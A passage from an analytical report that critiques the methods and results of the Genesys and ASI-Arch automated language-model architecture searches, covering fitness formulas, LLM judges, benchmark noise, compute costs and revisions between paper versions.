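Each of the first four rungs uses about the same total amount of computing, and together they would keep a machine with eight graphics processors busy for about 17 days. Genesys releases the larger runs gradually, with one at 31 million weights for every two or three at 14 million. Without this rule, early designs could use up the larger runs before better designs appeared.

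Genesys records each design's fitness and the number of model sizes at which it has been trained. The agents that write new designs mostly choose parents that have high fitness and have been tested at several sizes. The part that runs training mostly picks designs that have high fitness but have had few tests. About 15% of the time, each picks weaker designs instead, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one family.

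### Papers and test results as guidance

The experiments produced 1,162 new designs, of which 1,062 completed training and evaluation. Each design cost an average of about $29 in language-model fees, not counting the cost of training.

To find out which sources of information helped, Cheng and colleagues ran reduced versions of the search and tracked the average fitness of a moving group of 50 designs over the first 300:

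| Version | Rise in average fitness | Designs that failed in training or evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% | 8.6% |
| Without the research literature | 3.37% | 7.7% |
| Without test results | 2.20% | 27.3% |
| Only the five seeds as parents, new designs as reference material | 2.81% | 23.7% |
| Only the five seeds | 0.01% | 21.1% |

Using test scores to choose parents helped most. By 500 designs the full system had gained 5.87%, while the gain for the version that chose parents without using scores had fallen back to 1.69%. The benefit of the literature is less certain, because the difference is under one percentage point and the table gives a single figure for each version, with no measure of variation between runs. The full search continued to 1,000 designs and ended 7.13% above its starting point, with signs of levelling off.

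A search that built on its own discoveries clearly did better than one that kept returning to the human seeds. But these percentages compare Genesys with itself, so they don't show that it produced better designs than the people who made the seeds.

### Five discovered designs against five human ones

Cheng and colleagues compared the five best discovered designs with five human designs. They trained the discovered designs at 125 million weights on 25 billion tokens and at 350 million weights on 50 billion. The human designs were four of the seeds and RWKV7, the successor to RWKV6. Three of the discovered designs come from recurrent or fixed-memory models, one from RetNet and one from the transformer. Two compress the memory with vector quantization, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list.

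| Design | What it does | Average at 125 million | Average at 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geogate (discovered) | Adds gates to a transformer's attention to counter biases about word position | 57.66 | 61.81 |
| GPT | Standard attention | 57.04 | 61.78 |
| Mamba2 | Fixed-size memory with decay | 58.37 | 61.45 |
| RWKV7 | Recurrent memory | 56.77 | 61.14 |
| HMamba (discovered) | Arranges two Mamba2 layers in a hierarchy for long texts | 58.39 | 60.61 |
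| HippoVQ (discovered) | Summarises the past at several time scales and favours important events | 57.06 | 59.80 |
| RetNet | Compromise between attention and fixed-size memory | 55.94 | 59.78 |
| TTT | Memory that trains as it reads | 55.66 | 59.71 |
| SRN (discovered) | Adapts RetNet to text that arrives as a stream | 55.72 | 59.57 |
| VQH (discovered) | Combines a gated, compressed memory with several time scales | 56.21 | 59.05 |

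At 350 million weights, Geogate's average score across the nine benchmarks is 0.03 points higher than GPT's, and the other four discovered designs average lower than GPT. Geogate scores higher than GPT on five benchmarks and lower on four. One benchmark, WNLI, has only 71 questions, so one more correct answer there would have raised GPT's average by 0.16 points and put it ahead of Geogate.

The abstract's statement that the best designs outperform GPT, Mamba2 and others on six of nine benchmarks is true only of the five discovered designs as a group. For each benchmark, the paper in effect compares the highest score among the five discovered designs with the highest among the five human ones. HMamba has two of the six wins, and the other four discovered designs have one each. No single discovered design beats all the human ones on more than three benchmarks.

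Each side has five entries, so if all ten designs were equally good, the discovered side would win about four or five of the nine benchmarks, and six or more about a quarter of the time. At 125 million weights it won seven, and luck alone would produce seven or more wins about one time in eleven. Most of the winning margins are only a point or two, which is partly noise on benchmarks this small.

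One of the winning scores also looks like a mistake. The paper reports 65.52% for SRN on WNLI, but the benchmark has 71 questions, so the nearest possible scores are 64.79% and 66.20%. Even without SRN's score, a discovered design would win WNLI, because HMamba scored 64.79% and the best human design scored 63.38%.

The set-up also makes the comparison harder to judge fairly. Cheng and colleagues chose the nine benchmarks from 29 after the search, keeping mainly those on which the discovered designs' scores differed and at least one design did clearly better than chance. That could favour the discovered designs. They trained the human designs with published settings and the discovered ones with the search's settings, which could favour either side. Compute was not matched either, since a design could differ from GPT in size by up to 20% and train several times more slowly.

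The rankings also changed between neighbouring rungs of the ladder. HMamba was 1.35 points ahead of GPT at 125 million weights and 1.17 points behind at 350 million. The five discovered designs averaged 0.25 points more than the human ones at the smaller size and 0.60 points less at the larger. Ten designs are too few to establish a trend, but rankings that change this much are a poor basis for choosing between designs with similar scores. The evidence shows only that Genesys found designs roughly as good as respected human ones at small scale, which no earlier system of this kind had done for language models.

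### Whether people can follow the designs

Cheng and colleagues see the unit tree as an interpretable record because a reader can compare two designs part by part. They did not test how well people understand the designs, leaving "qualitative analysis on the intelligibility of the design artifacts" to future work. No such study of Genesys's designs seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The printed code for VQH does not seem to match its proposal, which the reviewer agent rated 4.5 out of 5. According to the proposal, the model's state at each word mixes new content with its state at the previous word. The code looks for the "previous state" among the variables that one block passes to the next, so it would receive the state of the same word from the block below. The unit that should hold longer-term memory looks in the same place. The paper's general template for units also passes on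 only the variables that a unit specifies by name, and these units specify none. Taken literally, the printed code gives VQH no way to use any word except the current one, though the version that the team trained may have differed. Code with this fault would still pass the check for leaks from later words, because the model would use only the current word.

Cheng and colleagues ran a small test of whether a design's parts predict its performance. They gave a simple statistical classifier only the names of the units in each design and had it predict which of four fitness bands the design fell into. It was right for 62% of the designs held back for testing, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common band. The classifier missed all eight designs in the top band, whose success most needs explaining.

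The closest work on whether people can understand such programs concerns much shorter ones. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) examines rules that language models evolved for packing items into as few containers as possible. It counts a rule as interpretable only if someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat Best Fit, a standard human-designed rule. It concludes that two of the evolved rules fail this test. The researchers eventually worked out how one of the two behaves by watching it pack items rather than by reading its formula.

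## How does ASI-Arch work, and what did its 1,773 experiments produce?

ASI-Arch starts from one human design, DeltaNet, and changes only its attention layer, whereas Genesys started from five designs. Its developers, based largely at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, published a paper with very large claims in July 2025 and replaced it with a more modest version in October 2026. Both versions describe the same system and report mostly the same counts.

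### Three agents and a shared pool

Three agents handle each experiment. The Researcher designs a candidate architecture and writes its code, the Engineer trains and tests it, and the Analyzer studies the results and writes a report for later rounds. The agents run on o3 and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models released in April 2025.

The system keeps a pool of the 50 designs with the highest fitness so far. For each new candidate, the Researcher receives one parent from the top ten and four other designs from the pool for reference. It gets the code of all five, along with the original rationale, the test results, the Analyzer's report and notes on related research.

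The Researcher then rewrites the parent's layer, following a prompt that Xu and colleagues print in full. The layer's computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text's length, and its code must process text in chunks so that it trains efficiently. The layer must also keep the same inputs, outputs and name, so every program in the search defines a layer called DeltaNet, whatever it computes. The prompt contains repeated calls for "breakthrough" and "revolutionary" designs, but also an instruction to consider removing old features when adding new ones.

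Many copies of this process run in parallel and share one database. The system tests 200 designs before it first updates the pool, so that an early success doesn't steer everything that follows. It then updates the pool after every 50 new designs, or about 31 times in the whole search.

The notes on research come from about 100 papers on linear attention and related methods. A language model read each paper and extracted one to three entries, about 150 in total. Each entry describes a problem, the paper's method for solving it and the state of the field at the time. When the Analyzer finds a weakness in a candidate, the system searches for the three entries whose problems are most similar and stores them with the candidate's record. For example, if a design forgets early parts of a text, the search might return an entry from a paper on better long-range memory.

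To make this matching work, the extraction prompt includes an instruction to predict which benchmarks each method should improve. One of those benchmarks, FDA, tests whether a model can extract facts from US Food and Drug Administration documents, but the prompt wrongly describes it as "few-shot data augmentation tasks". The error matters because models with fixed-size memories are known to struggle to find facts in long documents. It can't change any candidate's test results, but it can mislead the system's reasoning about them.

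### Checks for repetition and faulty code

Before training a new design, the system runs a similarity search to find the earlier designs with the closest rationales, and GPT-4.1 judges whether the new idea repeats them. If it does, the Researcher gets a different prompt that lists the repeated ideas and suggests looking in other fields, such as signal processing, neuroscience or thermodynamics.

This check covers only the system's own past proposals, so an idea published in 2020 counts as new the first time ASI-Arch proposes it. It also compares descriptions instead of programs, so two designs with different rationales can pass even if their code does nearly the same thing.

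Next, o3 reads the code and repairs faults. It must fix any leak of later words into earlier predictions, any hidden step whose computation grows with the square of the text's length, and any code that works only for a fixed number of texts at once. It has instructions to be lenient about the design's logic, because new approaches "may seem unusual but work". If training crashes or takes too long, GPT-4.1 reads the error messages and makes the smallest repair it can. These repairs save ideas that a simpler system would discard over a programming error, but the program that finally runs may differ from the one the Researcher wrote. The only safeguard is an instruction to preserve the design's intent.

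### How ASI-Arch looks for leaked text

The system runs a second check for leaks after training. It discards any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the candidate had access to the words it was supposed to predict. DeltaNet's loss at this scale was 4.5749, so the cut-off is about 4.12. The lowest loss among the successful designs listed in the 2025 paper was 4.3071, well above the cut-off.

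The rule catches severe leaks but not slight ones. A fault that exposes only a few later words, perhaps where two chunks meet, might lower the loss by 3% and pass for a real improvement. The rule would also reject a real improvement of more than 10%, though nobody expects one that large from a change to this layer. Genesys's direct test for leaks, which used altered text, had neither weakness. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the search, mentions extra tests for leaks on the larger models, where they matter most.

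### Small models and short training

In the first stage, every candidate is an eight-layer model with about 20 million weights. It trains for 2,000 steps, each on 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 1.05 billion tokens in total. The system then tests it on 500 questions from each benchmark. This stage took about 10,000 GPU hours, or between five and six per candidate.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the weights, rises gradually over the first 1,000 steps. This warm-up takes up half of the training, so the test partly measures how quickly a design starts to learn. The comparison is fair in that every candidate and the baseline get the same treatment, but a design that learns quickly at first may not perform well after long training.

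The two human-designed reference models, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, are hard to tell apart at this size. They averaged 36.23% and 36.60% on seven benchmarks, and their losses differed by less than 0.2%. Tests at this size can therefore be used to rule out bad designs, but they are a weak basis for ranking good ones.

### The fitness score, with numbers

A candidate's fitness is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

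fitness = [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's score] / 3

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Xu and colleagues measure both improvements relative to DeltaNet and consider only differences of up to 10%. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The judge is a language model that scores each design from 1 to 10 based on its test results, complexity, efficiency and originality. Its instructions set DeltaNet's score at 5 and Gated DeltaNet's at 10.

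For example, FusionGatedFIRNet, one of the finalists, had a loss of 4.4233 at 20 million weights, 3.3% lower than DeltaNet's. Its benchmark average was 39.37%, 8.7% higher than DeltaNet's in relative terms. If an improvement of 10% enters the sigmoid as 5, these improvements enter as 1.66 and 4.33, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.84 and 0.99. If the judge gives the architecture 7 out of 10, its fitness is (0.84 + 0.99 + 0.70) / 3, or 0.84.

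The table applies the same scaling to the two human designs. The scaling and the judge's score of 7 are assumptions for this example, and the other inputs come from the 2025 paper.

| Design | Loss, after squashing | Benchmarks, after squashing | Judge | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

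More than three-quarters of Gated DeltaNet's lead over DeltaNet comes from the judge, whose marks for these two designs people had fixed in advance.

The revised paper includes some scores from reruns, given as totals out of 3. A total of 2.5161 corresponds to a fitness of 0.84. The two squashed improvements can each be at most 1, so the judge's score must account for at least 0.5161 of that total.

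### Why the judge matters more as the search goes on

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. With the scaling above, going from 0% to 1% better than DeltaNet on the benchmarks raises a design's squashed score from 0.50 to 0.62, but going from 8% to 9% better raises it only from 0.982 to 0.989. The judge's marks don't go through the sigmoid, so each extra mark adds 0.1. A 1% benchmark gain is therefore worth slightly more than one of the judge's marks early in the search, but less than a tenth of a mark late in the search.

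By then most designs in the pool are well ahead of DeltaNet, and their squashed scores are close together near the top. The judge's ratings account for most of the remaining difference, so a new design with a small but real advantage in testing can rank below an older one that the judge rated higher.

The developers intended this. Xu and colleagues argue that capping each measure keeps the search from improving one at the expense of the others, and they report that the pool's raw losses and benchmark scores kept improving after the fitness curve flattened. *ASI-Evolve* describes the later stage as "broader subjective refinement" and adds that 78% of the strong designs from the second half of the search were improvements on designs from before round 900. That fits the description, but it would also happen if early designs kept their places in the pool because better test results no longer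 counted for much.

The scheme depends on the judge recognizing good designs, which is hard to verify. In Genesys, a language model's scores for proposals had almost no correlation with later test results. ASI-Arch's judge has an easier task because it scores designs after they are tested. But scoring originality or elegance still assumes that these qualities lead to better results at larger scale, and the fitness formula includes no check of that assumption.

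### From 1,773 candidates to 105

Of the 1,773 candidates, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks at 20 million weights. Most candidates were modifications of designs that already beat DeltaNet, so even a modification that changed nothing important would usually pass. The 1,350 are better thought of as branches of one family than as separate discoveries. Their names are similar too. About nine in ten of the successful designs that the 2025 paper lists have some form of "gate", "router" or "fusion" in their names.

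The team then removed designs that were too complicated or had too many weights, enlarged some of the rest to about 340 million weights, and trained each on 1 billion tokens. This took roughly another 10,000 processor-hours. In the revised count, 105 of these designs beat the human baselines, and the paper calls these state of the art. That label is based on short training runs of about three tokens per weight, versus about 77 in Yang and colleagues' comparison of human designs.

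The 2025 paper lists results at both 20 million and 340 million weights, and the small test did not reliably identify the designs that did best at the larger size. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark average at 20 million weights, 40.69%, but was in the lower half of the list at 340 million. OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter had the highest average at 340 million, 44.58%, but scored only 37.03% at 20 million. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet had the lowest loss at 20 million and one of the higher losses at 340 million. The list contains only designs that passed both tests, which makes any relationship between the small and large results look weaker than it is, so the small test may well have been good at separating strong designs from weak ones.

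### The five finalists

The team chose five designs for the largest tests. All of them run several paths in parallel, including DeltaNet's own memory, and they differ mainly in how they divide weight among the paths:

- PathGateFusionNet decides in two steps, first between copying the input directly and using context, then among several kinds of context.
- ContentSharpRouter learns how decisively to favour one path over the others.
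- FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path an independent gate.
- HierGateNet guarantees every path a minimum share, which it adjusts to the input.
- AdaMultiPathGateNet sets the mixture separately for every token and penalises mixtures that rely on a single path.

The 2025 paper's own results don't support its description of these five as "top-performing". More than 50 of the listed designs had a higher benchmark average at 340 million weights than ContentSharpRouter, one of the five, and OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, which led the list, isn't a finalist. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu and colleagues more accurately call the five "representative" designs that cover a range of approaches. The later tests therefore show how well five varied members of the family did, rather than the best 5 of 105.

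### What changed between the two versions

The paper's first version was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with moves that experts had not expected. The paper presented ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research". The revision drops the title and the comparison to AlphaGo.

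| | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* | *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* |
| Candidates tested at 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Past the first filter | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Trained at 340 million weights | About 400 | About 150 |
| Beat the baselines at that size | 106 | 105 |
| Largest test of the finalists | 340 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |

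The evidence better supports the more modest wording. People chose the starting design, the reading list, the benchmarks and the fitness formula, and the system then searched for improvements to one layer of small models. It did this with little help and at a scale that no human team would attempt by hand. That is impressive, but it is much less than superhuman research ability.

The first version also announced a scaling law for discovery, a regular relationship between computing power and the number of breakthroughs. Xu's own web page, *ASI-Arch*, lists this "first scaling law" among the project's results, next to the older count of 106 designs. The revised version's abstract omits the law. The claim was weak because the number of designs that meet a fixed standard can only go up as a system tests more of them. If one candidate in 17 succeeds, twice as many candidates will yield about twice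 as many successes, even if the search doesn't improve.

The design missing from the new count is almost certainly SpectralContextMixer, which appears in the 2025 list of successes but not in the revised one. At 20 million weights its loss was 5.1512, about 13% worse than DeltaNet's, so it should have failed the first filter under the paper's rule. No other design in the 2025 list did worse than DeltaNet on this measure. At 340 million weights it did slightly better than Gated DeltaNet, which may be why it was included. The revised list has 105 rows but 100 different names, so there could be slightly fewer than 105 distinct designs.

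The disagreement over how many designs the team trained at 340 million weights matters more. Roughly one in four beat the baselines if the team trained about 400, but 70% did if it trained about 150. In the second case, passing the small test was a much better sign of success at the larger size. Either way, the team didn't test most of the 1,350 promising candidates beyond 20 million weights.

### Is ASI-Evolve a second success?

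*ASI-Evolve*, from March 2026, presents a general system for AI research and applies it to three problems: designing architectures, cleaning training data and improving a reinforcement learning method. For the architecture search, it reports 1,773 rounds, 1,350 candidates, 105 successes and the same five finalists as ASI-Arch. The scores for models with 1.3 billion weights and the percentages for where the design ideas came from exactly match those in the revised ASI-Arch paper. Weixian Xu is the first author of both papers.

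Two separate searches could not produce such a match, so this is the same run under a new name and gives no independent evidence that the method works. A reader could easily miss this because *ASI-Evolve* cites the ASI-Arch paper only once, in its introduction and on a different point.

The two papers give different amounts of training data for the models with 1.3 billion weights used in the final test. *ASI-Evolve*, by Xu and colleagues, gives 100 billion tokens, while the revised ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion. The results fit the larger number better. DeltaNet reached a perplexity of 17.00 on Wikipedia text and Gated DeltaNet reached 16.84, close to what Yang and colleagues found for the same two designs after 100 billion tokens. Models trained on only 15 billion tokens would probably have done clearly worse.

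*ASI-Evolve* adds some evidence about which parts of the system matter, though from a much easier problem. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible, and each attempt takes minutes at most. Xu and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran each version three times. Without the Analyzer, the search started well but then stalled for long periods. Without the notes on earlier work, it started slowly and caught up later. However, the notes for this task included the best known total, about 2.635, and advice on how to reach it, so removing them also removed hints about the answer. The tests also ran with the judge switched off, so they don't measure the effect of the judge's score, which was the most influential part of the fitness score late in the architecture search.

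## Do ASI-Arch's designs beat human ones by more than noise and extra cost?

At 1.3 billion weights, the five ASI-Arch finalists all scored slightly higher than DeltaNet, the design their search started from. They probably predict text a little better than DeltaNet, but their benchmark lead is so small that much of it could be luck, and nobody has shown that they would still lead if DeltaNet were given the same amount of compute.

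The table gives the results Xu and colleagues report in *ASI-Evolve*. Eight of the 14 benchmarks also guided the search, and the other six were new. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that is a poor measure for models this small.

| Design | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Eight search benchmarks | Six new benchmarks | All 14 | Without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 50.30 |
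| Gated DeltaNet (human) | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 50.18 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 50.68 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 50.71 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 50.64 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 50.78 |
| HierGateNet | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 50.93 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 51.24 |

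The finalists' average lead over DeltaNet is 0.56 points, or about one more correct answer in every 180 questions. The lead is 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on the new ones. This drop is only weak evidence that the search partly overfit to its own benchmarks, because the finalists' lead over Mamba2 rises from 0.07 points on the old benchmarks to 0.42 on the new ones. The new benchmarks are also coarse. One extra correct answer on QA4MRE, where scores move in steps of one question in 120, shifts the six-benchmark average by 0.14 points.

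### Where "nearly three times" comes from

Xu and colleagues describe their best model's gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times that of the best human design. FusionGatedFIRNet beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points and Mamba2 beats it by 0.34, a ratio of 2.9. This compares the best of five discovered designs with a single human one. The average gain of the five is about 1.6 times Mamba2's.

Mamba2 is also an odd choice for measuring human progress on DeltaNet, because it isn't a modification of DeltaNet. The direct human successor, Gated DeltaNet, was meant to improve on DeltaNet but did 0.58 points worse in this test.

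That result is hard to reconcile with the original comparison by Yang and colleagues, who put Gated DeltaNet 3.2 points ahead of DeltaNet on eight benchmarks. Gated DeltaNet's average is nearly the same in both studies (55.3 in theirs, 55.1 on ASI-Arch's eight search benchmarks), but DeltaNet's rises from 52.1 to 55.8. Something other than the architecture, perhaps the training settings or the choice of text, apparently raised DeltaNet's average by more than three points. If human progress is measured by Yang and colleagues' 3.2 points, the best finalist's gain is less than a third as large.

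### BoolQ and the model that always answers yes

The first version of the ASI-Arch paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), reported a larger headline gain with smaller models. Liu, Nan and colleagues trained the finalists at 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens. PathGateFusionNet had the highest average over eight benchmarks, 48.51%, compared with 46.54% for DeltaNet.

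More than half of that two-point lead comes from BoolQ, where PathGateFusionNet scored 60.58% and DeltaNet 52.23%. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes/no questions from real Google searches with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. In its development set, "yes" is correct 62.17% of the time, so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten every model in the 340-million-parameter comparison, human-designed or discovered. When scores are this low, a higher one may mean only that the model says "yes" more often.

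BoolQ is an erratic benchmark, as the scores of the two human designs show. Gated DeltaNet scored 7.9 points higher than DeltaNet at 340 million weights but 6.6 points lower at 1.3 billion. BoolQ alone accounts for four-fifths of Gated DeltaNet's overall deficit at the larger size.

Leaving BoolQ out does not erase the finalists' lead. At the smaller size, PathGateFusionNet's gain over DeltaNet shrinks from 1.98 points to 1.07, but all five finalists still have higher averages than the three human designs. At the larger size, FusionGatedFIRNet's gain shrinks only from 0.97 points to 0.93, and all five finalists remain ahead of DeltaNet, though PathGateFusionNet falls just below Mamba2.

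### How much an average moves by chance

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training text, so a different seed produces a slightly different model with slightly different scores. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) recommends that when two training set-ups are compared, the improvement should be larger than the variation between seeds. The revised ASI-Arch paper doesn't give results from more than one seed for any finalist, so any estimate of that variation has to come from other people's models.

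Scores on a single benchmark can vary a good deal. *Signal and Noise* (2025) finds that, for models with a billion weights, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 copies saved during training. The finalists all score lower than DeltaNet on ARC-Challenge, by at most 1.3 points.

Average scores vary less than scores on single benchmarks, because errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers took a model with 1.6 billion weights that was 90% trained and finished training it three times on different text. The standard deviation was between 0.1 and 0.9 points for individual benchmarks and 0.1 points for the ten-benchmark average. These figures must understate the full variation, because the three copies shared the first 90% of their training.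 *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes, concludes that language-model training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

Whether the finalists beat DeltaNet depends heavily on which figure for the random error in one model's average is right. If that error is 0.1 points, the difference between DeltaNet and the mean of five finalists has an error of about 0.11, and a lead of 0.56 is convincing because it is five times as large. If each model's average has an error of 0.5 points, the error in the difference is about 0.55, and a lead of 0.56 could easily be chance.

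Most of that error comes from DeltaNet, because its one score serves as the baseline for all five comparisons. If DeltaNet's run was unlucky, every finalist looks better by the same amount. Five wins over one run are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent wins. A few more runs of DeltaNet with different seeds would have resolved much of this uncertainty, using less computing than the finalists required.

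### The best of many

Choosing a winner after testing many designs adds a bias of its own. Imagine 150 designs that are all exactly as good as the baseline, each tested once with a random error of 0.5 points. About half will appear better than the baseline, and the luckiest will on average appear better by about 1.3 points. The expected size of this illusion grows slowly with the number of designs:

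| Equally good designs tested | Apparent lead of the best one, with an error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 150 | 1.3 |

A fresh test removes the bias, since the luck doesn't carry over.

Liu and colleagues list scores for designs with 340 million weights, trained on only 1 billion tokens. In one respect, these scores are much like this imaginary case. The designs' averages have a standard deviation of about half a point, and the leader, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, is about 1.1 points above the typical design on the list. Luck alone could produce a lead of that size, so the benchmark results give little reason to think that any one of these designs is better than the rest.

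These results suggest that the family as a whole is better than the human designs under this short training. On average, the listed designs scored between 1.3 and 1.4 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. If all 150 designs had been only as good as Gated DeltaNet, about 75 would have scored higher by luck, with an average lead of 0.4 points. Instead, 105 scored higher, and by a much larger margin. An unlucky run of Gated DeltaNet could explain part of that margin, but the run would have to be very unlucky, and DeltaNet scored even lower.

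The team ran new tests on the five finalists at 1.3 billion weights and had not picked them purely by score, so selecting them from 150 designs should not have inflated these results. Singling out the best of the five afterwards does inflate the apparent gain. That design, FusionGatedFIRNet, scored 0.41 points above the finalists' average, a gap that luck could produce among five equally good designs if the error is half a point. The finalists' average gain of 0.56 points is therefore a better estimate of what the search achieved than the 0.97 in the paper's abstract.

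### Better evidence from loss and perplexity

When the 340-million-weight models train, each step covers about half a million tokens, so the loss at even a single step is a steadier measure than accuracy on a few thousand questions. The training loss is also a fair measure of prediction here, because the models trained on a small part of a much larger collection of text and had little chance to memorise it.

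The discovered designs did clearly better by this measure. After a short training run at 340 million weights, DeltaNet had a loss of 3.5055 and Gated DeltaNet 3.4768. All 105 designs in the revised list finished lower. The best, HybridGateFlow, reached 3.3998, a perplexity about 10% lower than DeltaNet's and 7% lower than Gated DeltaNet's. The team chose these designs because they had beaten the baselines, so it isn't surprising that none did worse, but many of the gaps are several times larger than the gap between the two human designs.

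The advantage remained after longer training. At 1.3 billion weights, every finalist had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than all three human designs, although HierGateNet beat Mamba2 by only 0.01. The finalists' average perplexity was 4.8% lower than DeltaNet's and 2.9% lower than Mamba2's.

Results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, were more mixed. Three finalists had lower perplexity than every human design. ContentSharpRouter beat DeltaNet but not the other two human designs, and AdaMultiPathGateNet was worse than all three. Taken together, the perplexities make it likely that the search found a real but modest improvement in predicting text, at least when every model is trained on the same amount of text.

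### Slower, and heavier on memory

The finalists read the same amount of text as DeltaNet but needed more time and memory to do it. According to the measurements in the revised paper, they train at 68% to 82% of DeltaNet's speed, so a given text takes them 22% to 47% longer to process, and they use 1.4 to 2 times its memory.

This matters because more training also improves a model. In the time a finalist takes to train on 100 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on 122 to 147 billion. The extra text would lower DeltaNet's perplexity, but the published results don't show by how much. The finalists' lead might shrink or disappear if the models were compared at matched compute, as developers of some later systems have done with theirs. Someone choosing a design for a large model would want that comparison, since computing time usually limits training.

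Some of the slowdown could be temporary. Optimised low-level code can make the same calculation run much faster, but Liu and colleagues did not write any for the new designs. They describe it as labour-intensive work for a later stage. Xu and colleagues add that the search works on the layer's design and can't produce this code. The language-model judge penalised computationally demanding designs, but Xu and colleagues concede that its marks cannot guarantee that a design will match the speed of the best human implementations.

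Better code would not remove all the extra work, because the finalists' additional paths need their own operations and their intermediate results have to stay in memory during training.

### Are the discovered designs larger?

A bigger network usually predicts text better whatever its design, so architectures should be compared at nearly equal numbers of weights. It is unclear whether ASI-Arch's were. Liu and colleagues write that most designs throughout the search had between 400 and 600 million weights, with many between 600 and 800 million after the early rounds. The models trained in the search itself had only about 20 million, so these figures are presumably the sizes the designs would have in the larger layout, where the baseline, DeltaNet, has about 340 million. If so, a typical discovered design was between 18% and 76% larger than DeltaNet.

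Liu and colleagues point out that the designs did not keep getting larger as the search went on, and infer that the gains did not come from adding more and more components. But the early designs could have already added a few large parts to DeltaNet, and all the designs derived from them could have kept that advantage.

The team removed designs with too many weights before the tests at 340 million, so the successful ones may be closer to DeltaNet in size than these figures indicate. However, the first version gives the target as 400 million weights in one place and 340 million in another.

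The later accounts use rounded sizes of 20 million, 340 million and 1.3 billion weights. *ASI-Evolve* reports that the largest models have 24 layers and a width of 2,048 numbers per token. Two designs with the same layers and width can still differ in size, because every router and filter inside a layer adds its own weights. Exact counts next to each score would let readers tell whether a higher score came from a better arrangement or a bigger network.

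### The scaling law for discovery

In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a formula for how quickly a model's loss falls with more computing power, tested over a range in which the power grows many times over. Developers use it to predict how good a larger model will be. The scaling law for discovery in the first ASI-Arch paper is based instead on a graph of the number of successful designs against the computing hours used, where the points lie close to a straight line.

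A constant success rate would produce the same line. If each candidate costs c hours and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes after H hours is:

N(H) = p × H / c

ASI-Arch used about 20,000 hours on 1,773 candidates, or 11.3 hours each including the larger tests, and 106 of the candidates (6%) succeeded. At a constant rate, that would mean 53 successes after 10,000 hours and 212 after 40,000. If the system had got better at discovery as it learned, successes per hour should have increased.

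The line does show that the search did not run out of successful designs within its budget, since it would have flattened if that had happened. This is a modest finding, because the standard for success stayed fixed while the parent designs improved. A design that barely beats the baseline also counts as much as one that beats it easily.

A graph of quality against computing hours would be more informative. Liu and colleagues come close by reporting the average loss and benchmark score of the 50 designs in the pool, both of which kept improving throughout the search. Benchmark scores would improve somewhat even if the designs didn't, because the best 50 of 1,773 noisy scores will be higher than the best 50 of 200. The steady fall in loss is harder to attribute to luck. But these results come from one search with one starting point, so they can't be used to predict what ten times the computing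 power would find.

Online critics of the first version also objected that the law rested on a single graph. Others asked for evidence that designs that win as small models also win as large ones, and pointed out that Liu and colleagues had not checked how consistently the language-model judge scored designs. In later tests on larger models, with 1.3 billion weights, five designs kept some advantage, but five are too few to establish how well results from small models predict results from large ones.

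### Reruns and a rival search system

The revised paper also reports two reruns of the search, which help show whether it works more than once. It scores them by the search's fitness total, one-third of which comes from the language-model judge, so a high total doesn't establish that the resulting designs beat human ones. Two reruns are also too few to estimate how much the outcome varies, and they don't replace training the finalists again with new seeds.

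Another experiment compares ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source program in which language models improve code by repeatedly mutating and testing it. DeltaNet's loss at 20 million weights is 4.3861 in this experiment but 4.5749 in the main list of results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure would put DeltaNet ahead of more than half of the successful designs in that list, including the finalist FusionGatedFIRNet at 4.4233. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different training settings, in which case their losses can't be compared. If the settings were the same, losses would vary between runs by more than most of the improvements that the search selected for.

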